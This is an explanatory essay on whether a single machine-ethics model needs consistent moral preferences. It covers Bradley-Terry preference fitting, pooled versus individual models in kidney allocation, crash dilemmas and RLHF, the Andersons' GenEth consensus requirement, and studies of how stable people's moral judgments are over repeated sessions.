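# Consistent moral preferences as a condition for a single machine ethics model

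## What a single moral decision model is and what must be consistent

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how automated systems should choose between actions that help some people and harm others. Because philosophers don't all accept the same ethical principles, some researchers use surveys instead. They ask many people to judge moral cases, fit a statistical model to the answers, and use the model to decide new cases. A *unified model* is a single model that makes moral decisions this way for many users. *Respondents* are the people whose answers are used to build or test it, and a *scenario* is a case they judge, whether described in words or simulated.

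Most proposals concern decisions that a person could not easily make case by case. When a self-driving car's brakes fail, for example, there is no time to ask anyone. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a model for that emergency from answers on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors say whom such a car should spare. They meant it only for crashes that technical measures cannot avoid and the law does not settle.

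Kidney exchange is another candidate. Patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them can swap donors, and software finds the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Several sets can tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used respondents' moral preferences only to break those ties.

Language models also learn from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two replies, a *reward model* learns from those picks to score replies, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes these steps. The scoring formula is the one used for crash victims and kidney patients, although annotators judge many things besides morality. Delphi, the language model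 introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), was trained more directly, on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments on everyday situations, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022).

### From answers to scores

Surveys usually use a *pairwise comparison*, a scenario in which the respondent picks one of two options. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about a patient an allocation policy morally ought to take into account. They kept the three most popular kinds of fact and reduced each to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 respondents compared all 28 pairs. Half of the respondents saw the patients in reverse order, to cancel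 out any habit of picking the one shown on top.

Crash scenarios hold more detail. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each option by 22 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 character types, from pregnant women to dogs. No survey can cover every pair of options that such a list allows, so the model has to extend the answers to pairs nobody judged, and it does so through the features. Each option $x$ gets a score, which is a weighted sum:

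$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ (say, the number of children) and $w_j$ is the weight that the respondent puts on it. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the respondent picks $x$ over $y$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x)-s(y))}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and its S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied this formula to crash dilemmas and called the weights a respondent's "moral principles".

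Ruth, an invented respondent, chooses which of two patients should receive a transplant. She gives a weight of 1.5 to each decade of life the transplant is expected to add and 0.5 to each child who depends on the patient. Patient K would gain three decades and has no children, so K scores 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5. Patient L would gain two decades and has one child, so L scores 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that Ruth picks K is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

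In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) write the formula for comparing two kidney patients as weights multiplied by the differences between the patients' features, so a feature on which the patients are equal has no effect on the result.

The model gives Ruth a probability of choosing each option even though her weights are fixed. The standard justification is that her valuation of each option varies randomly around its score from moment to moment, and she picks whichever is higher at the time. If this variation follows a Gumbel distribution, her choice probabilities follow the logistic curve exactly. Noothigattu and colleagues assume a normal distribution instead, which gives a curve of nearly the same shape. In practice, the analyst starts with the known answers and has a computer search for the weights that make them most probable.

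A model can also skip the features and give each option its own score $s$. With $p = e^{s}$, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ becomes $p_x/(p_x+p_y)$. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this version with an imaginary survey in which 100 people compare three patients in pairs. Patient a beats b 63 times, a beats c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. The best-fitting values of $p$ are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. The fit is close but cannot be exact, because the model has only two free ratios to match three percentages.

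The formula requires the odds of a over c to equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c. In the imaginary survey, that product is about 2.35 to 1, or 70 in 100, compared with 72 in 100 in the data. Anyone who fits such a model therefore assumes, before seeing any answers, that answers to different pairs are consistent in this way.

A model does not need explicit weights. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) describes a neural network that predicts the choice directly from the features of the two options, without assuming how people combine those features. However, the network does not produce a list of weights that anyone could inspect.

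### Pooled and individual models

A *pooled model* is a single set of scores or weights fitted to everyone's answers, as if one person had given them all. Freedman and colleagues fitted one to their 289 × 28 = 8,092 comparisons. RLHF normally pools answers too. According to *PEBS* (2026), the standard procedure drops the label that records which annotator gave which answer. An *individual model* is fitted to one respondent's answers only. Boerstler and colleagues fitted one for each participant, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each person a separate set of weights in the same logistic formula.

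The difference shows when a second respondent joins Ruth. Omar, also invented, puts 0.5 on each decade and 1.5 on each child. For him K scores 1.5 and L scores 2.5, so he picks K only 27 times in 100. If he and Ruth both answer the question many times, K wins half of all the comparisons, so the pooled model gives the two patients equal scores and predicts that each will be chosen half the time. That describes neither Ruth nor Omar, who each clearly favor one patient. *PEBS* similarly objects that when annotators use a 0–100 rating scale differently, the pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches none of them.

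*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that pooling assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) called the same assumption unrealistic in her own team's pooled model.

Pooling is also not neutral between respondents. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, such as a vote or an average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled fitting amounts to a hidden aggregation rule, which depends on whose comparisons enter the data and how the analyst fits them. Pooled scores are also easy to misread as amounts of value. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if respondents prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, it does not follow that the young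 patient is worth nine times as much to society.

Fitting a separate model to each person avoids the blending but requires more data from each person. A session on the Moral Machine has 13 scenarios, while Kim and colleagues describe the options by 18 features, so one session yields fewer answers than there are weights to estimate. They therefore treat each respondent's weights as a draw from a bell curve around the group's average, which lets them use the group's answers to help estimate weights that one person's answers can't determine. A single model still requires combining the individual ones, which Noothigattu and colleagues do by averaging all respondents' weights for each feature.

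### Four meanings of "consistent"

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, observe that the standard survey methods assume people have stable preferences, and often that a linear formula orders them. They also ask how anyone could build a unified model for people who reason in different ways. Both concerns are about consistency, which can mean that the same person answers the same scenario the same way on two occasions, that one person's answers to different scenarios are compatible, that different people give the same answer to a scenario, or that one set of weights predicts everyone's choices.

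A hypothetical survey can help distinguish these. Patients K and L are as before. Patients M and N each have two children, but M would gain one decade and N would gain three. Four respondents compare the same four pairs on Monday and again on Friday. Each cell lists Monday's choice, then Friday's.

| Respondent | K or L | L or M | K or M | L or N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | K, K | L, L | K, K | N, N |
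| Omar | L, L | M, M | M, M | N, N |
| Ines | K, K | L, L | M, M | N, N |
| Piet | K, L | L, M | K, M | N, N |

*Response stability* is the percentage of times a respondent gives their most frequent answer when shown the same scenario repeatedly. Ruth, Omar and Ines score 100% on every pair. Piet scores 50% on the first three pairs, the lowest score possible with two options. A survey that asked only on Monday would have recorded the same answers for him as for Ruth. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling preferences about kidney allocation repeatedly over time to separate settled views from passing ones.

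*Coherence* is the property that one person's answers to different scenarios could all come from a single ranking of outcomes. Piet's answers are coherent on each day taken separately, although he ranks K above L above M on Monday and reverses that order on Friday. Ines's answers are stable over time but not coherent. She picks K over L, L over M, and then M over K, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Her rule might be to go by years of life unless one patient has two more children than the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains cycles in a similar way, as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

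Coherent preferences do not always fit a weighted sum. Suppose a fifth respondent asks only whether a patient has any children, and compares years of life when both or neither do. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) discusses this sort of threshold. This respondent would rank L above M above K, which is coherent. But picking L over K requires a child to weigh more than a decade, and picking L over M requires a child to weigh less than a decade, so the formula cannot reproduce her ranking.

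*Agreement* is the degree to which different respondents give the same answer to the same scenario. Ruth and Omar are both stable and coherent, but they disagree on three of the four pairs. Everyone agrees on the last pair because N is better than L on both features. They agree even though Piet wavers, Ines's preferences form a circle, and Ruth and Omar give the features opposite weights, so agreement on an easy scenario is weak evidence of stability, coherence or shared weights. *Consensus* means agreement above a stated threshold. On Monday three of the four respondents prefer K to L, and whether 75% counts as consensus depends on the threshold a study sets.

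A pooled model has to fit all 32 answers with one set of weights. Ruth's weights reproduce all eight of her own answers but only two of Omar's eight. Across both days, K beats L in five of eight answers, L beats M in five of eight, and K beats M in three of eight. The first two results favour decades over children, and the third favours children over decades. Because K and M are twice as far apart as the other pairs, the third result affects the fit twice as much and exactly cancels the first two. The best-fitting model therefore gives a decade and a child the same weight, ties K, L and M, and predicts a 50% chance for each option in every contested pair, which is accurate for Piet and wrong for the other three.

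If all four respondents had been like Piet, the pooled model would have been right about each of them. One set of weights would have described the whole group, even though each person wavered and so sometimes disagreed with the others. Two respondents like Ruth and two like Omar would produce the same totals as four like Piet, and so the same pooled model. An analyst can tell the two groups apart only by recording who gave each answer.

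## Why agreement matters when one model decides for many people

A unified model makes the same choice for everyone who depends on it. Unless those people agree, it acts against some people's moral views every time, and the survey answers it is based on may not show the disagreement. The case for requiring agreement therefore has a moral part, about whether the model should be allowed to decide at all, and a statistical part, about how to interpret its weights.

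### The Andersons' consensus requirement

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, argue in *GenEth* (2014) that explicit ethical principles should guide autonomous systems and that a consensus of ethicists should determine those principles. They conclude that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they exclude decisions on which there is "no consensus at present among ethicists". The later wording is stricter because it rules out questions that ethicists have never considered. It also allows machines to decide a question once ethicists come to agree on it.

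Agreement matters partly because people should be able to ask a machine's makers why it acted as it did. In the Andersons' method, each clause of a principle comes from particular cases, so an engineer can trace an action to the clause that selected it and then to the cases behind that clause. This explanation justifies the action only to people who accept the verdicts in those cases. Machine Ethics, the Andersons' project site, therefore lists finding cases of general agreement as the first step.

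The Andersons expect the requirement of agreement to exclude little. They argue that most ethicists accept that there is agreement on many particular cases, both about which facts matter and about what to do. This is their reply to people who hold that no action is ethically correct because all value judgments are relative to a society or an individual. They add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. *GenEth* (2018), a journal version of the work, repeats that consensus is likely in many areas where autonomous systems will operate.

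Their 2015 paper describes the sort of decision they have in mind. A robot in a care home reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, so the robot accepts the delay. His doctor has said that he will be in a lot of pain if he goes too long without the dose. When that point is near, the robot reminds him again, and when he ignores it, the robot fetches a nurse. Few ethicists would object to any of this, but these decisions are much easier than deciding whom a car should hit.

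### How GenEth learns a principle

GenEth is a program that works out a principle for one domain by taking an ethicist through a series of cases. It builds on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a *prima facie duty*, which is binding unless another duty outweighs it. Ross's followers held that we know by intuition which duty outweighs the others in a particular case. GenEth searches for a general rule that gives the same answers as those intuitions.

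In the Andersons' driving example, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and an automated system must decide whether to take control of the car. Three *features* matter in the first two cases: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. GenEth scores each feature of each action with a whole number, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature has a corresponding *duty* to maximize or minimize it. All three duties here are to maximize, so the duty scores are the same as the feature scores.

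In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane when an object is ahead, and the ethicist judges that the driver should keep control. In Case 2, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist judges that the driver should lose control. The scores below are in the order collision, lane, autonomy.

| | Take control | Leave driver in control | Preferred action | Positive case | Negative case |
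|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Leave driver in control | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Case 2 | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Take control | (0, 2, −2) | (0, −2, 2) |

The *positive case* is the preferred action's scores minus the other action's scores. In Case 1, the two actions differ only on autonomy, where leaving the driver alone scores 2 more. The *negative case* reverses the subtraction and represents the wrong verdict. GenEth has to find a principle that accepts every positive case and no negative case.

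A principle consists of minimum values for these differences. Writing $\Delta d_i$ for the amount by which action $a_1$ does better than action $a_2$ on duty $i$, the principle has the form

$$p(a_1,a_2) = (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_m \ge v_{1,m}) \vee \dots \vee (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{n,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_m \ge v_{n,m})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Action $a_1$ is preferable if it meets all the minimums inside at least one pair of brackets.

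GenEth begins with every minimum at −2, the lowest possible difference, so the principle accepts everything. It then raises the minimums until the principle accepts no negative cases. For Case 1 it only needs to raise the minimum for autonomy to −1, which rejects (0, 0, −2) and still accepts (0, 0, 2).

That rule gets Case 2 exactly backwards. It rejects (0, 2, −2), because taking control costs 2 on autonomy, and it accepts (0, −2, 2), so it would let the driver go on drifting. GenEth now raises the minimum for lane-keeping to −1, which excludes the wrong verdict. To admit the right one, it adds a second set of minimums as an alternative:

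$$(\Delta \text{lane} \ge -1 \ \wedge\ \Delta \text{autonomy} \ge -1)\ \vee\ \Delta \text{lane} \ge 1$$

This accepts both positive cases and neither negative case. The technique, inductive logic programming, learns logical rules from examples and counterexamples. The Andersons chose it partly because agreed cases are scarce and statistical methods need many examples. They also say they proved in earlier work that a weighted sum of duties cannot capture how duties interact.

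A rule can match every verdict the ethicists agreed on and still give an answer that all of them would reject. Suppose two actions differ only in that one is better at preventing a collision. The rule above accepts the comparison in both directions, so it ranks the actions as equally good. The principle that GenEth derives from all six published driving cases has the same gap, since one of its five alternatives sets no minimum for collisions. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything an assisted-driving system would do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

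### Opposite verdicts on identical cases

No set of minimums can both accept and reject the same list of numbers. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, GenEth detects a contradiction. The Andersons hold that an action cannot be right in one case and wrong in another that is ethically identical. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the scores leave out. If one case has a feature that the other lacks, the ethicist adds that feature. If a feature is present to different degrees and the scale is too coarse to show it, the ethicist widens the scale. If there is no such difference, one of the verdicts was wrong.

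Two more of their cases illustrate this. In Case 3, a driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital, and the verdict is to leave the driver in control. In Case 5, a driver is far over the limit with no apparent excuse, and the verdict is to take control. Suppose GenEth had recorded only autonomy and the speed limit, each as 1 or −1. In both cases, leaving the driver in control would then score 2 higher on autonomy and 2 lower on the speed limit than taking control, so the same numbers would have opposite verdicts. The published scores avoid this conflict in both of the ways just described. Case 3 has an extra feature, preventing imminent harm to a person, and the speeding in Case 5 is scored at 2 instead of 1.

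Given the same clash, a pooled model would fit a probability of 50%. GenEth's approach is better when the scores are incomplete, because it makes the ethicist look for what is missing. But it depends on the ethicist's judgment, because any two real situations differ in some way, and someone has to decide whether the difference is morally relevant.

The approach cannot resolve a difference in values. Ruth and Omar, the invented respondents from the previous section, disagree about patients K and L. K would gain one more decade of life than L, but L has one more child. Ruth chooses K, which gives the differences (1, −1), and Omar chooses L, which gives (−1, 1), so each verdict is the other's negative case. Because they judge the same two patients, no further fact about K or L can make both verdicts right.

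The Andersons say that where ethicists disagree, GenEth shows whether they are using different features, seeing different degrees of them or giving them different weights. Ruth and Omar differ in the weights they give. If two ethicists disagreed this way, the consensus requirement would bar a machine from choosing between K and L. It could still choose N over L, because both ethicists would.

### How often five ethicists agreed with GenEth

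The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned from the cases in about 60% of the questions, and the rest were new. Five ethicists, including the one on the project, answered the questions.

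The five ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth 123 times out of 140, or 88%. The project's own ethicist agreed with it on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven. All five agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11. Anderson and Anderson consider this a consensus on all 28.

Their threshold for consensus is therefore three out of five. No question had more than two dissenters, and the 17 dissents fell on 11 questions, so six questions only just met the threshold, with two dissenters each, and five had one dissenter. The project's ethicist never dissented, so on those six questions the four outside ethicists split two with GenEth and two against. Without the project's ethicist, the agreement rate falls to 85%, and GenEth has a majority on only 22 of the 28 questions.

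Disagreement was greatest over the refusal of treatment. The Andersons comment that machines are less likely to be used in this domain because it is ethically sensitive. Yet they had started from this dilemma years earlier, in a program called MedEthEx. Susan Anderson explained in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), that they wanted a type of dilemma "where the ethics is clear". MedEthEx learned from such cases that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and the refusal would cause any harm or forgo a large benefit. The test suggests that ethicists can regard a domain as settled and still disagree about questions within it, so anyone who applies the consensus requirement has to measure agreement rather than predict it.

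The Andersons think that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would improve the score. Rewording might clear up misunderstandings, but it might also steer the ethicists towards the features GenEth uses, which would raise the score without changing their views.

### How a pooled model hides a split

In surveys with thousands of respondents, no ethicist asks about each contradiction. The fitting procedure has to produce a single model from the contradictory answers, which can hide a deep disagreement.

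Suppose respondents choose between two kidney patients who are identical except that one has waited a year longer. Of the respondents, 70% put a weight of +2 on each year of waiting, because they think patients should take turns. The other 30% put −2 on it, because they expect the patient who has waited less to be healthier and to benefit more. Under the logistic formula, a member of the larger group picks the longer-waiting patient 88% of the time and a member of the smaller group 12% of the time. The share across everyone is

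$$0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.119 \approx 0.65$$

A pooled model has to fit this 65% with one weight, $\ln(0.652/0.348) \approx 0.63$. Nobody in the survey holds that weight. It also differs from the average of their weights, 0.8, because averaging probabilities along an S-shaped curve gives a different result from averaging the weights.

Suppose instead that every respondent has a weight of 0.63. Each of them picks the longer-waiting patient 65% of the time, so the survey produces the same data as it does for the divided population. But the two populations are very different morally. A policy of favoring the longer-waiting patient bothers nobody much if everyone's preference is weak, while in the divided population it goes against the firm view of nearly a third of people.

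*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes splits like this as cases of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the model. A passing lapse of judgment is hidden context, and so is the respondent's identity if the survey data are anonymous. Both have the same mathematical form, so a pooled model treats a lasting difference in values as noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for models in which the value of each option varies along a bell curve. Doubling all the average values and all the spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish strong but widely varying preferences from weak and uniform ones.

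Pooling can even reverse the direction of the average preference. If 70% of respondents had a weight of +1 and 30% had −4, the average weight would be −0.5, but about 52% of the pooled answers would be in favor, which gives a small positive weight. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) trace this to the curve that converts weights into choice probabilities. One answer per person reveals only the average choice probability, which can point the opposite way from the average strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of options by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't claim that averages are always the right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

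Disagreement also makes the result depend on the mix of options in the survey. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equal-sized groups and three options. One group values the options at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. When the third option makes up 2% of the options shown, the pooled ranking puts the second option above the first. When it makes up 4%, the first option ranks highest, although nobody's values have changed. If everyone had the same values, the mix of options would not affect the ranking, given enough data.

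Another of their examples has three groups of equal size who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Pooling the groups' preferences ranks medium first, although no group strongly favors it. With the values they give, the margin is very small, as medium beats each of the other lengths in only 50.3% of comparisons.

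Not all variation between people causes this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, except for some unusual distributions, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Ordinary mistakes might come close to meeting this condition, but a disagreement over waiting time does not, because it affects only some pairs of patients.

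### Detecting the split

An analyst may be able to detect the split when the amount of a feature varies. The table shows the percentage of choices that go to the longer-waiting patient in each population.

| Extra years waited | 70% at +2, 30% at −2 | Everyone at 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 69% | 78% |
| 3 | 70% | 87% |

In the divided population, the figure never passes 70% because the smaller group becomes more certain of its own answer. This pattern suggests a split but does not prove one, since the figures would also level off if everyone cared less about each additional year. For a feature that is either present or absent, the table would have only its first row.

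Shirali and colleagues prove that a single logistic model cannot represent a mixture of people who each follow a different logistic model. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, reports that an analyst can recover two groups from comparisons between every pair of at least five options, except for certain special combinations of scores. But the analyst has to assume that there are exactly two groups and that each follows the Bradley--Terry formula.

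Asking the same people twice is more direct. In the divided population, 79% of respondents would give the same answer both times, compared with 55% if everyone had a weight of 0.63. These figures assume that the second answer does not depend on the first, so respondents who remember and repeat their first answer would distort them. Shirali and colleagues find that two answers from each person are enough to partly correct the pooled result.

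Aiyer and Shao calculate how many repeats are needed to rank options by average value. With a well-designed method, the number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two options' averages. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. Existing datasets often lack even a few repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite LM Arena, a website where visitors compare language models' answers. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user.

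### Whether agreement is necessary

Many researchers would reject the consensus requirement because disagreement is the reason people vote. Noothigattu and colleagues ask how society could agree on ethical principles when even ethicists can't, and they propose combining people's opinions instead. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for procedures that come as close as possible to an "approximate" ethical truth. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite an argument by Conitzer and others that a combined system could be morally better than any single person because individual mistakes would cancel out.

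The statistical argument limits this position but does not refute it. A vote can deal fairly with the 70/30 split only if someone knows the split exists, and a pooled weight of 0.63 hides it. The individual models that Noothigattu and colleagues fit preserve that information, but averaging them loses it again and would give 0.8 here, another weight that nobody holds. Mistakes cancel out when they scatter in different directions around a shared view, but these respondents have no shared view about waiting time, so the differences between the two groups do not cancel out.

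The Andersons would object to aggregating public opinion even if the survey recorded it perfectly. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson says that ethics has experts like any other academic discipline, and that most people's intuitive decisions are partial and inconsistent. Susan Anderson adds that people often behave unethically and that machines should do better than copy them. The Andersons are therefore arguing for consensus among specialists, and they assume that specialists' agreement is a sign that they are right.

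### What a machine should do in hard cases

A machine that may act only on agreed principles has no guidance where people disagree. In one example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it hits the wall ahead, all three people inside will die, including a girl. If it swerves, it will kill an athlete and the dog he is taking across the road against the light. It cannot avoid the decision, because staying on course is also a choice.

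Until recently, Susan Anderson says, the Andersons opposed letting machines act autonomously where life-and-death decisions arise, because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the factors involved. That policy works when a person can step in, as when a hospital program passes a disputed case to a doctor, but nobody can take over from a self-driving car in time.

Michael Anderson says that when two conflicting duties are almost equally strong, the machine can choose either one if time runs out. This is reasonable when a single principle ranks two actions nearly equal. It fits Ruth and Omar less well because neither of them thinks patients K and L are tied, even though a coin toss would give each of them their way half the time.

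By 2021 Susan Anderson had made an exception for driverless cars. Human drivers are often distracted, tired or impaired, so she expects that replacing them would save lives. The public resists the cars, partly because one of them killed someone in Arizona. She suggests asking people what the cars should do when someone may die, publishing the results and adopting the majority's view, which might persuade the public to accept the cars. Her argument still relies on agreement, but about whether an imperfect rule is better than more deaths on the road. People might all agree on that even if they disagree about whom a car should spare.

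She considers this consistent with their long-held view that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, because humans would write the cars' rules and be accountable for them. By that reasoning, the restriction would exclude almost nothing, since humans also supply the cases behind every GenEth principle and the answers behind every survey model. The stronger part of her argument is that keeping a machine out of a domain also has drawbacks, which can be worse than those of acting without consensus.

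### Whose consensus counts

The requirement also has to specify whose agreement matters, which is itself disputed. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The customers nearly agree, but only because few of them need the grant. Requiring more agreement would not solve this, since a group can always reach a higher threshold by leaving out the people who dissent.

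Choosing ethicists avoids the bias of a customer base but raises a similar problem. The Andersons' test had five ethicists, one of whom had helped build the system, and on six questions the result depended on counting that person. Their interviewers ask whether ordinary citizens should have a say in a machine's principles, and whether designers should consider each culture's moral background. Susan Anderson replies that applied ethicists who know the domain should generally be involved rather than others, because they have expertise that others lack. For driverless cars, she accepts the majority's view, "probably for a particular society", and expects majorities to revise their policies over time, as they do with laws.

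She relies on agreement for a different purpose in each of her two answers. She consults ethicists because they are more likely to be right, and the public because people have to accept the cars before the cars can save anyone. A panel of ethicists could clearly agree on one answer to a crash scenario while a national survey showed clear agreement on the opposite answer. The cars would then follow the ethicists under the 2014 requirement and the public under her 2021 proposal.

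## Whether people give the same answer twice

Surveys about moral decisions usually present each scenario to a respondent once and treat the answer as that person's view. This is reasonable only if the person would have given the same answer on another day. Most people expect such consistency in moral judgments but not in tastes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) note in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that nobody criticizes a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next. But someone who says capital punishment is immoral one day and says it is not the next, having learned nothing new, seems inconsistent, and at least one of the two judgments must be wrong. The Andersons' GenEth program would require an ethicist to resolve such a contradiction, but a survey that asks each question only once cannot detect it.

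### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

A *sacrificial dilemma* asks whether someone should cause one death to save several people. In the classic example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave six such dilemmas to 288 people online, nearly all of them British, and repeated them 6 to 8 days later. They changed the characters' names so that fewer people would recognize the stories. Respondents rated each sacrifice from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither".

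| Dilemma | Correlation between the two ratings | Changed their rating | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second ones perfectly, and 0 that they did not predict them at all. The average here is 0.66, a little below the 0.70 that test designers often accept by convention. An earlier experiment by Helzer and others, with yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas, also found 0.66. But a correlation does not reliably show how many people changed their answer. The transplant dilemma has one of the lowest correlations in the table and also the fewest changes, probably because most people gave it similar ratings, which leaves little variation for a correlation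 to measure.

Changes of side matter most for a machine that has to act. On average, 14% of answers crossed the midpoint, and another 11% moved onto or off it. The answers that crossed moved by an average of 3.6 points on a scale that spans six points, so most of these changes were not small shifts around the middle. Although 46% of respondents never changed sides, a third did so on one dilemma and the rest on two or more, so the changes did not come from just a few erratic people.

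Few of the changed answers seem to have come from people thinking about the dilemmas and reaching a better view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this explanation by bringing 241 of the respondents back for a third round after another week. A considered change should last, but people who had changed sides on a dilemma once had almost five times the odds of changing sides on it again. Only 16% of respondents said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 19% of the changes. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness predicted the changes weakly or not at all.

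This evidence counts against reflection as the main cause but cannot rule reflection out. People who find a dilemma nearly balanced will tend to switch back and forth, and enough of them would produce the high odds even if a minority had changed their minds for good. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also concede that people are often wrong about the reasons for their judgments.

Although sacrificial dilemmas are meant to be hard, their retest correlations fall in the middle of the range for other questionnaires about moral reasoning and values, which is 0.44 to 0.82. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires used different scales and different intervals between tests.

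### Ten sessions on kidney patients

A rating one point from the middle may only mean that the person is undecided, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that later researchers offer two options instead. Boerstler and colleagues used this format, asking the same people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. They called a scenario uncontroversial if more than 90% of respondents agreed on it and controversial if fewer than 75% did.

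On the controversial scenarios, respondents departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average, with a spread of 14 to 15 percentage points around those averages. Since the rate can't fall below 0%, a spread that large means that many people hardly wavered while others wavered a lot. Answers were less stable when respondents took longer or found the decision difficult. The samples had fewer than 50 people, so the averages are not precise.

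### A larger study, and how to read its percentages

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions and in some cases five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. In each one, respondents judged 60 pairs of patients described by eight features. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients randomly on the left or right, so that people would not remember them. Two of the six were these:

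| Feature | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Life years gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Morbidly obese | Normal | Normal | Underweight |
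| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

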